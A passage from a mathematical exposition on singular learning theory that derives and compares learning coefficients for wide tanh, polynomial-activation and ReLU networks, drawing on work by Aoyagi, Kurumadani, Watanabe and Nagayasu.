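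With 10,000 units, $\lambda$ is 1/200 of half the parameter count. Adding another unit, which has two weights, raises $\lambda$ by $1/402$, whereas adding two weights to a regular model raises it by 1. Even though the true function is the simplest one possible, $\lambda$ exceeds any bound $B$ once the network has more than about $4B^2$ units. A linear network with one input and one output has $\lambda=1/2$ at every width, because $g_1$ is the only sum it has to control. The tanh network has a further sum for every odd power, and the weights added with each unit make it worthwhile to control slightly more of these sums.

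When $H=10{,}000$, the region that determines $\lambda$ has input weights of order $\varepsilon^{1/402}$. This is close to 1 for any realistic $\varepsilon$, so the formula applies to extremely large samples.

### Vandermonde-type singularities

Aoyagi has studied the equations $\sum_h a_hb_h^{\,p}=0$ as a family. A Vandermonde matrix has entries that are successive powers of a list of numbers. *Log canonical threshold and singularities in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2010) defines Vandermonde matrix-type singularities as those of $\|AB\|^2=0$, where $A$ holds the output weights and $B$ holds products of powers of the input weights, with total degrees $m_0,\ m_0+Q,\ m_0+2Q$ and so on. For tanh, $m_0=1$ and $Q=2$. Mixtures of normal distributions lead to the same family with $Q=1$, and mixtures of binomial distributions also belong to it.

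For one input, Aoyagi gives the exact coefficient for any number of outputs. With a true function of zero and a tanh network it is

$$\lambda=\frac{H+N(k^2+k)}{4k+2},\qquad k=\Big\lfloor\sqrt{H/N}\Big\rfloor ,$$

or about $\sqrt{HN}/2$. Each output has its own copy of every sum, so controlling a given power costs $N$ times as much, while the number of input weights stays the same.

The same paper gives the local learning coefficient at other perfect fits as a sum of contributions, one from each group of units whose input weights agree up to sign. This matters even when the true function is zero, because units can cancel one another at a large input weight. Suppose all 10,000 units of a network with one input and one output have input weights near the same nonzero value $b^*$, and their output weights add up to zero. An expansion around $b^*$ contains even powers as well as odd ones, so there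 are about twice as many sums to control. Aoyagi's formula then gives a local coefficient of 71, compared with 50 near the origin.

### More inputs or outputs do not restore a limit

A network with many inputs has more ways to arrange its weights, which might seem to leave room for $\lambda$ to stay bounded. A comparison with the one-input network rules this out. For $M$ inputs, $N$ outputs and a true function of zero, the sums to control are

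$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}a_{jh}\,b_{h1}^{\,p_1}b_{h2}^{\,p_2}\cdots b_{hM}^{\,p_M},$$

one for each output $j$ and each choice of powers whose total is odd. Take only the sums with $j=1$ and $p_2=\dots=p_M=0$. They involve the weights between the first input, the hidden units and the first output, and they are exactly the sums $g_p$ of a network with one input and one output.

Dropping the other sums can increase $K$ by at most a constant factor. So wherever the full network has $K\le\varepsilon$, the one-input network inside it has $K$ at most a constant times $\varepsilon$. The full network's volume is therefore at most of the order of the one-input network's volume, and the full network's $\lambda$ is at least as large. In algebraic terms, the ideal for the full network contains the ideal for the one-input network, and by a lemma in Aoyagi's paper, a larger ideal never has a smaller coefficient.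 So $\lambda\ge(H+k^2+k)/(4k+2)$ with $k=\lfloor\sqrt H\rfloor$ for any number of inputs and outputs, as long as the input distribution covers an open region.

The argument also works for true functions other than zero. Setting every input except the first to zero and looking at one output gives a one-input network with its own true function. Aoyagi's formula for one-input networks grows without limit as the width increases, whatever that function is. So for any true function that a tanh network can compute, $\lambda$ also grows without limit.

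Other selections of sums give sharper lower bounds. Keeping only those of degree one leaves the entries of the matrix product $AB$, which must all be zero for a linear network to compute the zero function. A tanh network with a true function of zero therefore never has a smaller $\lambda$ than a linear network of the same shape. For 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden units, this gives $\lambda\ge5{,}000$. Keeping the sums for one input and all outputs gives a bound of only 500, and keeping those for one input and one output gives 50.

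### An upper bound in the form of a shopping rule

For several inputs, the most convenient upper bound is the one in Kurumadani's 2026 paper. Let the true function need $H^*$ hidden units, and place the other $H-H^*$ units near zero. The bound is

$$\lambda\ \le\ \frac{(M+N)H^*}{2}+\frac{\text{number of items bought}}{2},$$

where a buyer with a limited budget buys as many items as possible, cheapest first, and may buy a fraction of an item. The first term is the smallest-network limit $d_0/2$. The second is the additional cost of the redundant units.

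| In the shop | In the network |
|---|---|
| Budget | $M(H-H^*)$, the input weights of the redundant units |
| Most items the buyer wants | $N(H-H^*)$, the output weights of the redundant units |
| Price of an item | the degree $p$ of a product of inputs, such as $x_1^2x_2$ for $p=3$ |
| Stock at price $p$ | $N\binom{p+M-1}{p}$, the number of such products times the number of outputs |

The output weights must cancel sums only of those degrees $p$ for which the $p$-th derivative of $\sigma$ at zero is nonzero. For a tanh network, these degrees are 1, 3, 5 and so on. A sum of degree $p$ counts as $p$ because shrinking all input weights by some factor shrinks the sum by the $p$-th power of that factor.

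With one input, one output and a true function of zero, there is one item at each price and the budget is $H$. The $k$ cheapest items cost $1+3+\dots+(2k-1)=k^2$, and the rest of the budget buys $(H-k^2)/(2k+1)$ of the next item. Half the total number of items bought, including the fraction, is the formula derived above. The search for the best $t$ and the buyer's problem have the same answer because they are two forms of the same linear optimisation.

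A second input changes how fast the upper bound on $\lambda$ grows with width. Take 10,000 tanh units, one output and a true function of zero. The network's Taylor expansion has 2 monomials of degree 1, 4 of degree 3, 6 of degree 5, and so on. To get the bound, count monomials from the lowest degree up until their degrees add up to 20,000, the number of input weights, then halve the count. The first 24 odd degrees contain 600 monomials, whose degrees add up to 19,000. The remaining 1,000 allows $1{,}000/49\approx20.4$ more monomials of degree 49. The count is therefore about 620.4, so $\lambda$ is at most about 310, while comparison with a one-input network gives $\lambda\ge50$.

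For a fixed number of inputs $M$, the number of products up to degree $P$ grows like $P^M$, and the sum of their degrees grows like $P^{M+1}$. If that sum is limited to a multiple of $H$, the number of products that fit is proportional to $H^{M/(M+1)}$. The exponent is $1/2$ for one input, $2/3$ for two and $10/11$ for ten, so with many inputs the bound grows almost in proportion to the width.

### Redundant units next to a true unit

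When the true function is not zero, redundant units can either sit near zero or duplicate a unit that the true function uses, sharing its output weight. Kurumadani compares the two arrangements for networks with one input. With one output, redundant units next to a true unit add terms of degree 2, 3, 4 and so on, because the true unit's own weights already account for the degree-1 term and even degrees also appear. Near zero, they add terms of degree 1, 3, 5 and so on.

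For each arrangement of the redundant units, $\lambda$ is $H^*$ plus half the number of terms of a series needed to reach the number of redundant units, counting a partial last term as a fraction. The series is $2+3+4+\cdots$ for redundant units next to a true unit and $1+3+5+\cdots$ for redundant units near zero. With one true unit and one redundant unit, $\lambda$ is 1.25 for the first arrangement and 1.5 for the second. The two arrangements give the same $\lambda$ at nine redundant units, because $2+3+4$ and $1+3+5$ are both 9. Beyond nine, placing the redundant units near zero gives the smaller $\lambda$, which is about $H^*+\tfrac12\sqrt{H-H^*}$. For two outputs, this change comes after four redundant units.

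The most favourable perfect fits change as a network gets wider. In a slightly oversized tanh network they contain a duplicated unit, and in a much wider one they contain many units with small input weights.

### Where the rule is exact

For one input, the rule gives the exact value for tanh if we use the better of the two places for the redundant units. For several inputs, it gives an upper bound, which can be too high. The derivation assumes typical input weights, for which the sums impose independent conditions on the output weights. Kurumadani proves that the bound is exact if these conditions are independent for every nonzero choice of input weights. If they are not independent for some special choices, the region around those choices might have a larger volume.

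In a linear network with $M=N=H$, the rule gives $M^2/2$, but the learning coefficient is about $3M^2/8$. For a tanh network with 10 inputs, 10 hidden units and 10 outputs, the rule gives an upper bound of 50, and the linear network inside the tanh network gives a lower bound of 37.5.

The bound depends on the activation function. The table gives the result for a network with one input, one output and 10,000 units when the true function is zero. Swish is a smooth function shaped much like the ReLU.

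| Activation function | Degrees on sale | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\tanh z$, $\sin z$, $\arctan z$ | 1, 3, 5, 7, … | 50 |
| swish, $z/(1+e^{-z})$ | 1, 2, 4, 6, … | at most 50.2 |
| $e^z-1$ | 1, 2, 3, 4, … | 70.5 |

For every smooth activation function whose Taylor series has infinitely many terms, the bound on the learning coefficient grows with the width. The bound is higher when the series has more low-degree terms.

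### Polynomial activations level off

If $\sigma$ is a polynomial, it has finitely many terms, so the bound stops growing once the network is wide enough. For example, if we replace tanh with the first $k$ terms of its Taylor series in a network with one input and one output, the bound follows the tanh curve up to $H=k^2$ hidden units and then stays at $k/2$. With two terms, $z-z^3/3$, the bound reaches 1 at four hidden units and stays there.

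Kurumadani applies the rule to polynomials only when the true function is zero. The function-space limit extends the upper bound to every true function, provided that the network is wide enough and the output weights are trained. The functions $\sigma(b\cdot x)$ span a finite-dimensional space, so we can choose input weights for which the hidden units span it. Some choice of output weights then reproduces the true function, and changing the output weights alone moves the network in every direction of the function space. So $\lambda\le D/2$, as long as the prior covers that perfect fit. A network of squared units with fixed output weights has no perfect fit of this kind for the zero function, so its $\lambda$ could grow without limit.

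Like the ceiling for linear networks, this one does not depend on how simple the true function is. It is also very high when the number of inputs is large. For $z-z^3/3$ with 100 inputs and 100 outputs, $D$ is $100\times(100+171{,}700)=17{,}180{,}000$, so the ceiling is about 8.6 million. The rule gives that value only for networks with at least 515,200 hidden units.

At 10,000 units, the same network is far below its ceiling. The budget is 1,000,000. The 10,000 items that count 1 each against the budget use up 10,000 of it, and the remaining 990,000 covers 330,000 items that count 3 each. The bound is half the total of 340,000 items, or 170,000. A tanh network of the same size has the same bound, because the budget runs out before any fifth-degree items are included. So with many inputs and a moderate width, the bound is the same whether or not the Taylor series ends.

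### Training the hidden weights or leaving them fixed

$\lambda$ grows with width, but this growth is small compared with that of a network whose hidden weights stay fixed. Watanabe (2001) proved in *Learning efficiency of redundant neural networks in Bayesian estimation* that a layered network containing the true function has an asymptotically smaller free energy than a regular model. In July 2026, Watanabe compared two ways of training the same tanh network, with a true function of zero and standard normal priors. One draws the input weights at random, keeps them fixed and trains only the output weights, while the other trains all weights.

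With fixed input weights, the network is an ordinary linear regression on $H$ fixed functions of the input. These functions are linearly independent, so the model is regular, with $HN$ parameters and $\lambda=HN/2$. With one input, one output and 10,000 units, $\lambda$ is 5,000. Training the input weights as well doubles the number of trained weights but lowers $\lambda$ to 50. The network with fixed input weights reaches $HN/2$ only once there are enough examples to determine every output weight.

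Let $F_1$ be the average free energy when the hidden weights are drawn from the prior and then fixed, and let $F_2$ be the free energy when the learner also infers them. Then $F_1\ge F_2$ for any true distribution, any model and any number of examples $n$. This follows from Jensen's inequality, since $-\log$ is convex and $F_1$ averages $-\log Z$ over the hidden weights, while $F_2$ takes $-\log$ of the average of $Z$. The same ordering for generalization error also requires that the gap $F_1-F_2$ never shrinks as $n$ grows.

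To bound $\lambda$ for the trained network, Watanabe integrates over the output weights exactly, which is possible because the output is linear in them. What remains is an integral over the input weights, and restricting each $b_h$ to a size of $n^{-t}$ gives the same trade-off as before. For a large width, this yields

$$\lambda\ \le\ \alpha(M)\,H^{\frac{M}{M+1}}N^{\frac1{M+1}},\qquad \alpha(M)=\frac M2\left(\frac{2}{(M-1)!}\right)^{\frac1{M+1}}.$$

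The formula holds for any odd activation function whose Taylor series contains every odd power. Its exponent, $M/(M+1)$, is the same as the shopping rule's, but its constant is not the best possible. For two inputs, one output and 10,000 units, the formula gives 585 and the shopping rule gives 310, both far below the 5,000 of the network with fixed hidden weights.

For 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 units, Watanabe gives a learning coefficient of about 13,737 for the trained network and 500,000 for the fixed one. The first number comes from using the large-width formula outside its range. The formula assumes there are enough redundant units to control products of inputs up to a degree well above $M$. With 100 inputs there are about $4.5\times10^{58}$ products of degree 100, and 10,000 units are too few to control products beyond degree 3. Watanabe's bound before the large-width approximation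 is 170,000, the same as the shopping rule gives. The trained network's coefficient is therefore at most about a third of the fixed one's, but the bound does not establish the factor of 36 between the published numbers.

The trained network's $\lambda$ is at most $HN/2$, because making all output weights small already achieves that exponent. With one output ($N=1$), Watanabe's formula improves on this bound only if $H$ is greater than $2M^{M+1}/(M-1)!$, which is about 550,000 units for 10 inputs and about $2\times10^{46}$ for 100. The shopping rule lowers the threshold for 10 inputs to about 157,000 units. Below these widths, the known bounds don't show whether training the hidden weights of a single-output network lowers $\lambda$ at all.

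Watanabe interprets the result as evidence about two theories of very wide networks. In one, the parameters stay close to their starting values, and training amounts to regression with fixed functions of the input. In the other, the hidden layer learns its own functions. The calculation shows that the amount redundant units add to the learning coefficient differs between the two theories by a factor that grows with the width when there are few inputs. The calculation covers only the case where the true function is zero. For other functions, Watanabe relies on earlier work by Andrew Barron showing that trained hidden units approximate suitably smooth functions much more accurately than the same number of fixed ones.

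### Depth with repeated weights

There are far fewer results on smooth networks with more than one hidden layer. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives an algorithm that computes the exact local learning coefficient of any model with two parameters whose $K$ is equivalent to a polynomial. The paper applies it to networks with two inputs, two outputs and the activation function $z\mapsto z^q$, in which every layer uses the same symmetric matrix $W$. The diagonal entries of $W$ are $\theta_1+\theta_2$ and $\theta_2^2$, and both off-diagonal entries are $\theta_1^2$, so the network has only two parameters at any depth. The true function is zero, and the table gives the local learning coefficient at $\theta_1=\theta_2=0$. Empty cells mark cases that the algorithm did not finish within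 an hour.

| Activation | $L=1$ | $L=2$ | $L=3$ | $L=4$ | $L=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z^2$ | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/28 | 1/20 | 3/124 |
| $z^3$ | 3/4 | 3/16 | 3/52 | 3/160 | |
| $z^4$ | 3/4 | 3/20 | 1/28 | | |

Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues note that all the computed values agree with

$$\lambda=\frac{3(q-1)}{4(q^L-1)} .$$

A scaling argument shows that this formula holds at every depth. With one matrix, $K$ is comparable to $(\theta_1+\theta_2)^2+\theta_1^4+\theta_2^4$. The sum $\theta_1+\theta_2$ enters as a square and contributes $1/2$ to the coefficient, and the direction along which the sum stays zero enters as a fourth power and contributes $1/4$. With $L$ matrices, multiplying $W$ by a number $c$ multiplies the output by $c^g$, where $g=1+q+\dots+q^{L-1}=(q^L-1)/(q-1)$. Near the origin, the output of this network vanishes for all inputs only if $W$ is zero, so $K$ is comparable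 to $\|W\|^{2g}$. The condition $K\le\varepsilon$ becomes $\|W\|^2\le\varepsilon^{1/g}$, up to a constant, and the coefficient is $3/(4g)$.

So $\lambda$ falls with depth because a high power is flat near zero, and this needs the repeated weights. The same thing happens with a single linear weight used $L$ times, $f(x)=a^Lx$. When the true function is zero, $K$ is proportional to $a^{2L}$, so $\lambda=1/(2L)$. With $L$ separate weights, $\lambda$ is $1/2$ at every depth. The fall also depends on the true function. If the true slope is $0.5$, $K$ is zero only at nonzero values of the repeated weight and grows quadratically around them, so $\lambda$ is $1/2$ again.

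The exact values therefore give little information about networks whose layers have their own weights. For those networks, the bounds above cover one hidden layer, and Kurumadani lists deeper networks as future work.

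## ReLU networks and the cost of unused units and layers

Tanh is zero at only one point, so a redundant tanh unit changes the network's output unless its weights take exact values, and $\lambda$ grows without limit as units are added. ReLU is zero for every negative number, so a redundant ReLU unit outputs zero on every example when its total input is always negative, and small changes to its weights do not alter that.

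### Switching a unit off

Suppose that every input satisfies $\|x\|\le R$, and consider a hidden unit with weights $b$ and bias $c$, whose output is $\sigma(b\cdot x+c)$. Since $b\cdot x\le R\|b\|$, if $c<-R\|b\|$ then $b\cdot x+c$ is negative and the unit outputs zero on every input. This inequality is strict, so it still holds after small changes in $b$ and $c$, and the settings that satisfy it form an open region of the unit's parameter space.

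Now take a network with one hidden layer and no bias on its outputs,

$$f(x,w)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}a_h\,\sigma(b_h\cdot x+c_h),$$

and let the true function be zero. If all $H$ units are silent, the network computes zero exactly, whatever the output weights are. The perfect-fit set then has positive volume, and $V(\varepsilon)$ tends to a positive number as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. So $\lambda=0$ at every width. The prior probability of the silent region does fall as units are added, but this affects only the bounded part of the free energy.

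With a bias on each of the $N$ outputs, the learning coefficient $\lambda$ is $N/2$ at every width. When the hidden units are silent, only the output biases need to be close to their correct values, so $\lambda\le N/2$. For the lower bound, once all other parameters are fixed, $K\le\varepsilon$ confines each output bias to an interval of length at most $2\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$. The volume of the region where $K\le\varepsilon$ is therefore at most of order $\varepsilon^{N/2}$, which gives $\lambda\ge N/2$. The smallest network that computes zero has only the $N$ output biases as parameters, so $\lambda$ equals the smallest-network limit $d_0/2$ in this case.

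The hidden units need biases for this to work. If the inputs surround the origin, a unit without a bias is active on some of them unless all its weights are zero.

Smooth functions that resemble ReLU behave differently from it in the limit of many examples, though the difference can be hard to see in data. For a total input of $-10$, the swish function gives about $-0.00045$. With an output weight of 1, such a unit adds only about 0.1 to $nK$ at a million examples, which is barely detectable. The effect would become detectable with enough examples, and the learning coefficient for swish includes that eventual penalty.

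Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, call a unit of this kind stably unactivated. They study changes to the parameters that preserve the function, other than reordering the units of a layer and rescaling a unit. Rescaling multiplies a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divides its outgoing weights by the same number. Silent units are one of several sources of these other changes. Another is a pair of units in neighbouring layers that are never active on the same input, because the weight between them has no effect.

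In deeper layers, a unit can be silenced even when the data is unbounded. The outputs of a ReLU layer are never negative, so a unit in the next layer outputs zero on every input if its incoming weights and bias are all negative.

The number of independent ways a network's function can change depends on its parameters, even in a small network. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues, 2022) considers a network with one input, two hidden units and one output, with ReLU applied to the output as well. It has seven parameters. At one setting, the function has two bends, two slopes and a constant starting height, and small changes to the parameters can vary these five numbers independently. At another setting, the function is zero up to a single bend and then rises in a straight line, so only the bend and the slope can vary. The first hidden unit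 is still active on some inputs there, but the output ReLU removes its effect. If the data cover the bends, $K$ grows quadratically with changes in each of these numbers. The local learning coefficient is then $5/2$ at the first setting and $1$ at the second, while $d/2$ is $7/2$ at both.

### A bound for deep ReLU networks

For ReLU networks, $K$ need not be an analytic function of the weights, so Watanabe's formula for the free energy does not apply directly. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023) bound the free energy itself in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*.

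Let the learner have $L$ weight matrices and layers of $H_0,H_1,\dots,H_L$ units, where $H_0=M$ and $H_L=N$. The true function comes from a ReLU network with $L^*$ weight matrices and widths $H_0^*,\dots,H_{L^*}^*$, with the same inputs and outputs. Every unit outside the input layer has a bias. The theorem has three conditions on size:

- The learner is at least as deep as the true network, $L\ge L^*$.
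- Each hidden layer that the two share is at least as wide in the learner, $H_k\ge H_k^*$ for $k$ from 1 to $L^*-1$.
- Each extra hidden layer is at least as wide as the last hidden layer of the true network, $H_k\ge H^*_{L^*-1}$ for $k$ from $L^*$ to $L-1$.

Then the average free energy satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[F_n]\le nS+\lambda_{\text{ReLU}}\log n+C$$

for a constant $C$ that does not depend on $n$. If the inputs are bounded, or if none of them is ever negative, the coefficient is half the number of parameters in the true network:

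$$\lambda_{\text{ReLU}}=\frac12\sum_{k=1}^{L^*}H_k^*\,(H_{k-1}^*+1)=\frac{d_0}{2}.$$

For other inputs, Nagayasu and Watanabe add the term $\frac12H_2^*(H_1-H_1^*)$, which grows with the width of the learner's first hidden layer.

The next table applies both versions to a true network with 10 inputs, two hidden layers of 5 units and one output. This network has $5\cdot11+5\cdot6+6=91$ parameters.

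| Layers of the learner | $d/2$ | Bound, bounded inputs | Bound, other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-5-5-1 | 45.5 | 45.5 | 45.5 |
| 10-100-100-1 | 5,650.5 | 45.5 | 283 |
| 10-5-1000-1000-1 | 504,028 | 45.5 | 45.5 |
| 10-1000-1000-1000-1 | 1,007,000.5 | 45.5 | 2,533 |

With bounded inputs, a learner with two million parameters has the same bound on its learning coefficient as one with 91 parameters. With unbounded inputs, only the width of the first hidden layer matters, so the third learner still has a bound of 45.5 even though it has a million parameters.

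### How the extra units and layers drop out

The proof describes a region of the learner's parameter space in which the fit is good and most parameters are free to vary. For bounded inputs, we can build this region in five steps.

1. In each hidden layer $k$ from 1 to $L^*-1$, choose $H_k^*$ units to play the part of the true units. Give them the true weights and biases, to within $1/\sqrt n$.
2. Make every other unit in these layers silent. In the first hidden layer this takes a sufficiently negative bias. In later layers, negative incoming weights and a negative bias are enough.
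3. Let the weights leading out of silent units take any value, since they only ever multiply zero.
4. In each extra hidden layer, choose $H^*_{L^*-1}$ units to carry the signal forward, and silence the rest. Between one set of carrying units and the next, use the identity matrix plus small positive numbers, and give these units positive biases. The signal that arrives is never negative, so their total inputs stay positive and ReLU leaves them unchanged.
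5. Choose the output layer to undo whatever the extra layers did. If $z$ is the signal in the last true hidden layer, the carrying units end up with $Pz+q$, where $P$ is an invertible matrix and $q$ is a list of positive numbers. If the true output layer has weights $W^*$ and biases $b^*$, the learner's output layer uses $W^*P^{-1}$ and $b^*-W^*P^{-1}q$, again to within $1/\sqrt n$.

Only steps 1 and 5 use intervals that shrink with $n$, and these intervals apply to exactly $d_0$ parameters. All other parameters range over intervals of fixed length. The extra layers add no parameters with shrinking intervals, because ReLU is linear on positive numbers and the output layer can undo any invertible linear map. The entries of $P$ therefore don't need to match particular values.

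### From the region to the free energy

Errors in the copied weights pass from layer to layer, and the proof must show that they do not grow out of control. The key fact is that ReLU never increases a difference: $|\sigma(s)-\sigma(t)|\le|s-t|$ for any two numbers. Write $z_k$ for the outputs of the copied units in layer $k$ and $z_k^*$ for the outputs of the true units. Since silent units add nothing, the difference between the two obeys

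$$\|z_k-z_k^*\|\le\|W_k-W_k^*\|\,\|z_{k-1}\|+\|b_k-b_k^*\|+\|W_k^*\|\,\|z_{k-1}-z_{k-1}^*\| ,$$

where the norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The first two terms are the new error in layer $k$, which is at most of order $(\|x\|+1)/\sqrt n$. The third is the old error, multiplied by a fixed number. After finitely many layers the error is still of that order, so the outputs differ by at most $c\,(\|x\|+1)/\sqrt n$ for some constant $c$. Squaring and averaging over inputs gives

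$$K(w)\le\frac{c^2}{2n}\,\mathbb{E}\big(\|x\|+1\big)^2=\frac{C_1}{n}$$

everywhere in the region, provided that the inputs have a finite mean square.

The link to the free energy is the inequality

$$\mathbb{E}[F_n]\le nS-\log\int e^{-nK(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw .$$

The bound holds because $-\log\int e^{-g(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw$ is a concave function of $g$, so replacing the random log-likelihood ratio by its average can only raise the result on average. Shrinking the integral to the region can only raise it further. Inside the region, $e^{-nK}$ is at least $e^{-C_1}$. The region's prior probability is at least a constant times $n^{-d_0/2}$, because $d_0$ parameters lie in intervals of length of order $1/\sqrt n$. Minus the logarithm of the product of these two lower bounds is $\frac{d_0}2\log n$ plus a constant.

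The same region, with $\sqrt\varepsilon$ in place of $1/\sqrt n$, also gives $\lambda\le d_0/2$ by the single-region argument used for the earlier upper bounds.

### Inputs without a limit

The first hidden layer is an exception if the inputs can be arbitrarily large in every direction, because a unit there with any nonzero incoming weight is active on some inputs, however negative its bias. Nagayasu and Watanabe therefore let the redundant units in this layer be active and limit their effect on the next layer. Each redundant unit has $H_2^*$ outgoing weights into units that copy true units, and all of these weights must lie within $1/\sqrt n$ of zero. Its weights into redundant units of the second layer can stay negative, which helps keep those units inactive. The $H_1-H_1^*$ redundant units in the first layer add $\frac12H_2^*(H_1-H_1^*)$ to the coefficient. The argument assumes that the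 true network has at least two hidden layers, or that the learner has no extra ones.

For standard normal inputs, a different choice of parameters removes the extra term. Each redundant first-layer unit has a bias between $-2$ and $-1$ and an input weight vector $b$ of norm at most $\beta$. The unit is then active only when $b\cdot x$ exceeds 1, which has probability at most $e^{-1/(2\beta^2)}$. Taking $\beta=1/\sqrt{2\log n}$ makes this probability at most $1/n$. The unit's mean squared output is then also below $1/n$, which is small enough for the estimate above.

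Limiting the weights in this way multiplies the volume by a power of $\log n$, where the earlier choice multiplied it by a power of $n$. The free energy bound becomes

$$nS+\frac{d_0}2\log n+\frac{M(H_1-H_1^*)}{2}\log\log n+C ,$$

so $\lambda$ is at most $d_0/2$ for normal inputs too. The $\log\log n$ term is large, however. For the learner with three hidden layers of 1,000 units it is about 13,000 at a million examples, compared with 629 for $45.5\log n$.

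### What the bound implies for prediction error

The theorem gives an upper bound on the free energy. This bound does not limit how much the free energy increases from one example to the next, and that increase determines the generalization error. In the body of the paper, Nagayasu and Watanabe therefore state $\mathbb{E}[G_n]\le\lambda_{\text{ReLU}}/n$, up to smaller terms, only under the assumption that the error has an asymptotic expansion. The abstract's conclusion that the generalization error does not increase when the network is larger than necessary goes beyond the theorem.

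A weaker statement holds without that condition. Adding up the increases over the first $n$ examples gives

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\mathbb{E}[G_i]=\mathbb{E}[F_n]-nS\le\lambda_{\text{ReLU}}\log n+C .$$

The total error over $n$ successive predictions therefore grows at most logarithmically. For any $c > \lambda_{\text{ReLU}}$, $n\,\mathbb{E}[G_n]$ must also be at most $c$ at infinitely many sample sizes, because otherwise the sum would outgrow the bound. The error could still exceed $\lambda_{\text{ReLU}}/n$ at particular sample sizes.

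The theorem also assumes that some smaller ReLU network computes the true function exactly. Nagayasu and Watanabe relax this, requiring only that the smaller network's Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth be much smaller than $1/n$. For a given network and true function, the divergence doesn't change with $n$, so the condition eventually fails as $n$ grows unless the fit is exact.

The proof still gives something useful in this case. Suppose that a small network with $d'$ parameters fits inside the learner and has divergence $\kappa$ from the truth. Near its parameters, $K$ is at most $2\kappa$ plus a constant over $n$, so the free energy is at most

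$$nS+2n\kappa+\frac{d'}2\log n+C' .$$

Every small network that fits inside the learner gives a bound of this form. When there are few examples, the best bound comes from a crude approximation with few parameters, and as the number of examples grows, it comes from larger and more accurate networks.

### Going below half the parameter count

The bound $d_0/2$ does not account for the rescaling of hidden units. Each active hidden unit of the true network can be rescaled along one direction in weight space without changing the function. The region in the proof can extend along these directions instead of staying near a single copy of the true weights. Each direction removes one constraint and lowers the bound by $1/2$. For the true network with 91 parameters and 10 hidden units, this gives $\lambda\le40.5$.

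This value can be exact when the learner has the same shape as the true network. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick cite a proof by Phuong Bui Thi Mai and Christoph Lampert that in networks whose layers never get wider, such as 10-5-5-1, a positive-volume set of parameters has no symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling. If the true parameters belong to this set, and if small changes to them can move the function in all 81 directions that remain after rescaling, then $\lambda=40.5$.

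When the true function is simple in a way that ReLU units can exploit, the saving is larger. Take 10 inputs, 10 outputs and bounded data, and let the true function be a linear map of rank 2. A linear network with biases and a wide hidden layer has $\lambda=55$, whatever the rank of the map. A ReLU network can use two hidden units with biases large enough to keep them active on all the data, and silence the others. The two active units compute the map, and the output biases cancel the offset. The matrix then has to satisfy $2\cdot(10+10-2)=36$ conditions and the offset 10, so

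$$\lambda\le\frac{36+10}{2}=23$$

at every width from 2 upward. This is the coefficient of a linear network with exactly two hidden units and biases. A wide linear network cannot match it, because it has no open region of parameters in which a redundant unit has no effect.

### An exact formula for one hidden layer

Kurumadani's bound requires an analytic activation function, so it does not cover ReLU. For ReLU, Kurumadani refers to a result of Aoyagi. The formula in Aoyagi's 2025 paper applies to networks with one hidden layer, biases on the hidden units and no biases on the outputs.

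The formula divides the hidden units into groups, after removing every unit that stays at zero on all the data in a neighbourhood of the perfect fit. Write $\lambda_{\text{lin}}(M,H,N;r)$ for the coefficient of a linear network with one hidden layer. Then

$$\lambda=\sum_i\lambda_{\text{lin}}(M+1,\,H_i,\,N_i;\,r_i),$$

where group $i$ has $H_i$ units, $N_i$ is the number of outputs that count for it, and $r_i$ is the rank of its part of the true function. The extra input is the constant 1 that multiplies the biases. Aoyagi does not define the groups explicitly. The derivation splits the input space into regions on which the network is linear, which suggests that a group consists of units that are active on the same inputs.

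Suppose that each of the $H^*$ true units has its own activation boundary inside the data, and that all redundant units are silent. Every group then has one unit and rank 1, and contributes $(M+N)/2$, so $\lambda=H^*(M+N)/2$, which does not depend on the learner's width. This agrees with the bound from the previous subsection, since each true unit has $M+1+N$ parameters and one direction of rescaling.

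The proof compares $K$ with the squared coefficients of a polynomial. That comparison is valid when the region of inputs is fixed, but in a ReLU network the boundary between active and inactive inputs moves when the weights change. For a single unit, this movement does not invalidate the comparison. If the boundary moves by a small distance $t$, the function changes by an amount of order $t$ on all the active inputs, which adds a term of order $t^2$ to $K$. The inputs between the old and new boundaries add only a term of order $t^3$.

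When two units share a boundary, the larger effects can cancel. Let the true function be $\sigma(x)$ for one input uniform between $-1$ and $1$, and let the learner compute

$$f(x)=\tfrac12\sigma(x-t)+\tfrac12\sigma(x+t).$$

For $x\ge t$ both units are active and $f(x)=x$, and for $x\le-t$ both are inactive and $f(x)=0$, so $f$ matches the target in both regions. Between $-t$ and $t$, $f$ differs from the target by a triangle of height $t/2$, which gives $K=t^3/24$.

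Near the perfect fit $t=0$, the total slope and the average position of the two bends each contribute $1/2$ to the local learning coefficient. The distance between the bends enters as a cube and contributes $1/3$, so the local value is $4/3$. With the two units treated as one group, Aoyagi's formula gives $\lambda_{\text{lin}}(2,2,1;1)=1$, because it leaves out the cubic term. Treating them as separate groups gives 2.

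In this example, the error does not affect the learning coefficient of the whole model, because when one of the two units is silent, the local value is 1, which is below $4/3$. The opposite happens in a slightly oversized tanh network, where duplicating a true unit gives a smaller coefficient than placing the redundant unit near zero. Aoyagi's formula should be reliable at perfect fits where no two active units share a boundary inside the data, and it needs correction elsewhere.

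Aoyagi's formula covers ReLU networks with only one hidden layer, so it cannot establish that their learning coefficient $\lambda$ falls as layers are added, as it does in deep linear networks. Aoyagi nevertheless presents the result as extending this property to ReLU networks. For deeper ReLU networks, Nagayasu and Watanabe's bound rules out unlimited growth with depth but does not show that $\lambda$ falls.

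### Convolutional networks and skip connections

Convolutional networks slide small filters over an image. With $3\times3$ filters, a layer with $h$ input channels and $h$ output channels has nine weights for each input-output pair and one bias for each output channel, or $9h^2+h$ parameters in all. A skip connection adds the input of a block of layers to the block's output. Residual networks, or ResNets, use skip connections to make networks with more than 100 layers trainable.

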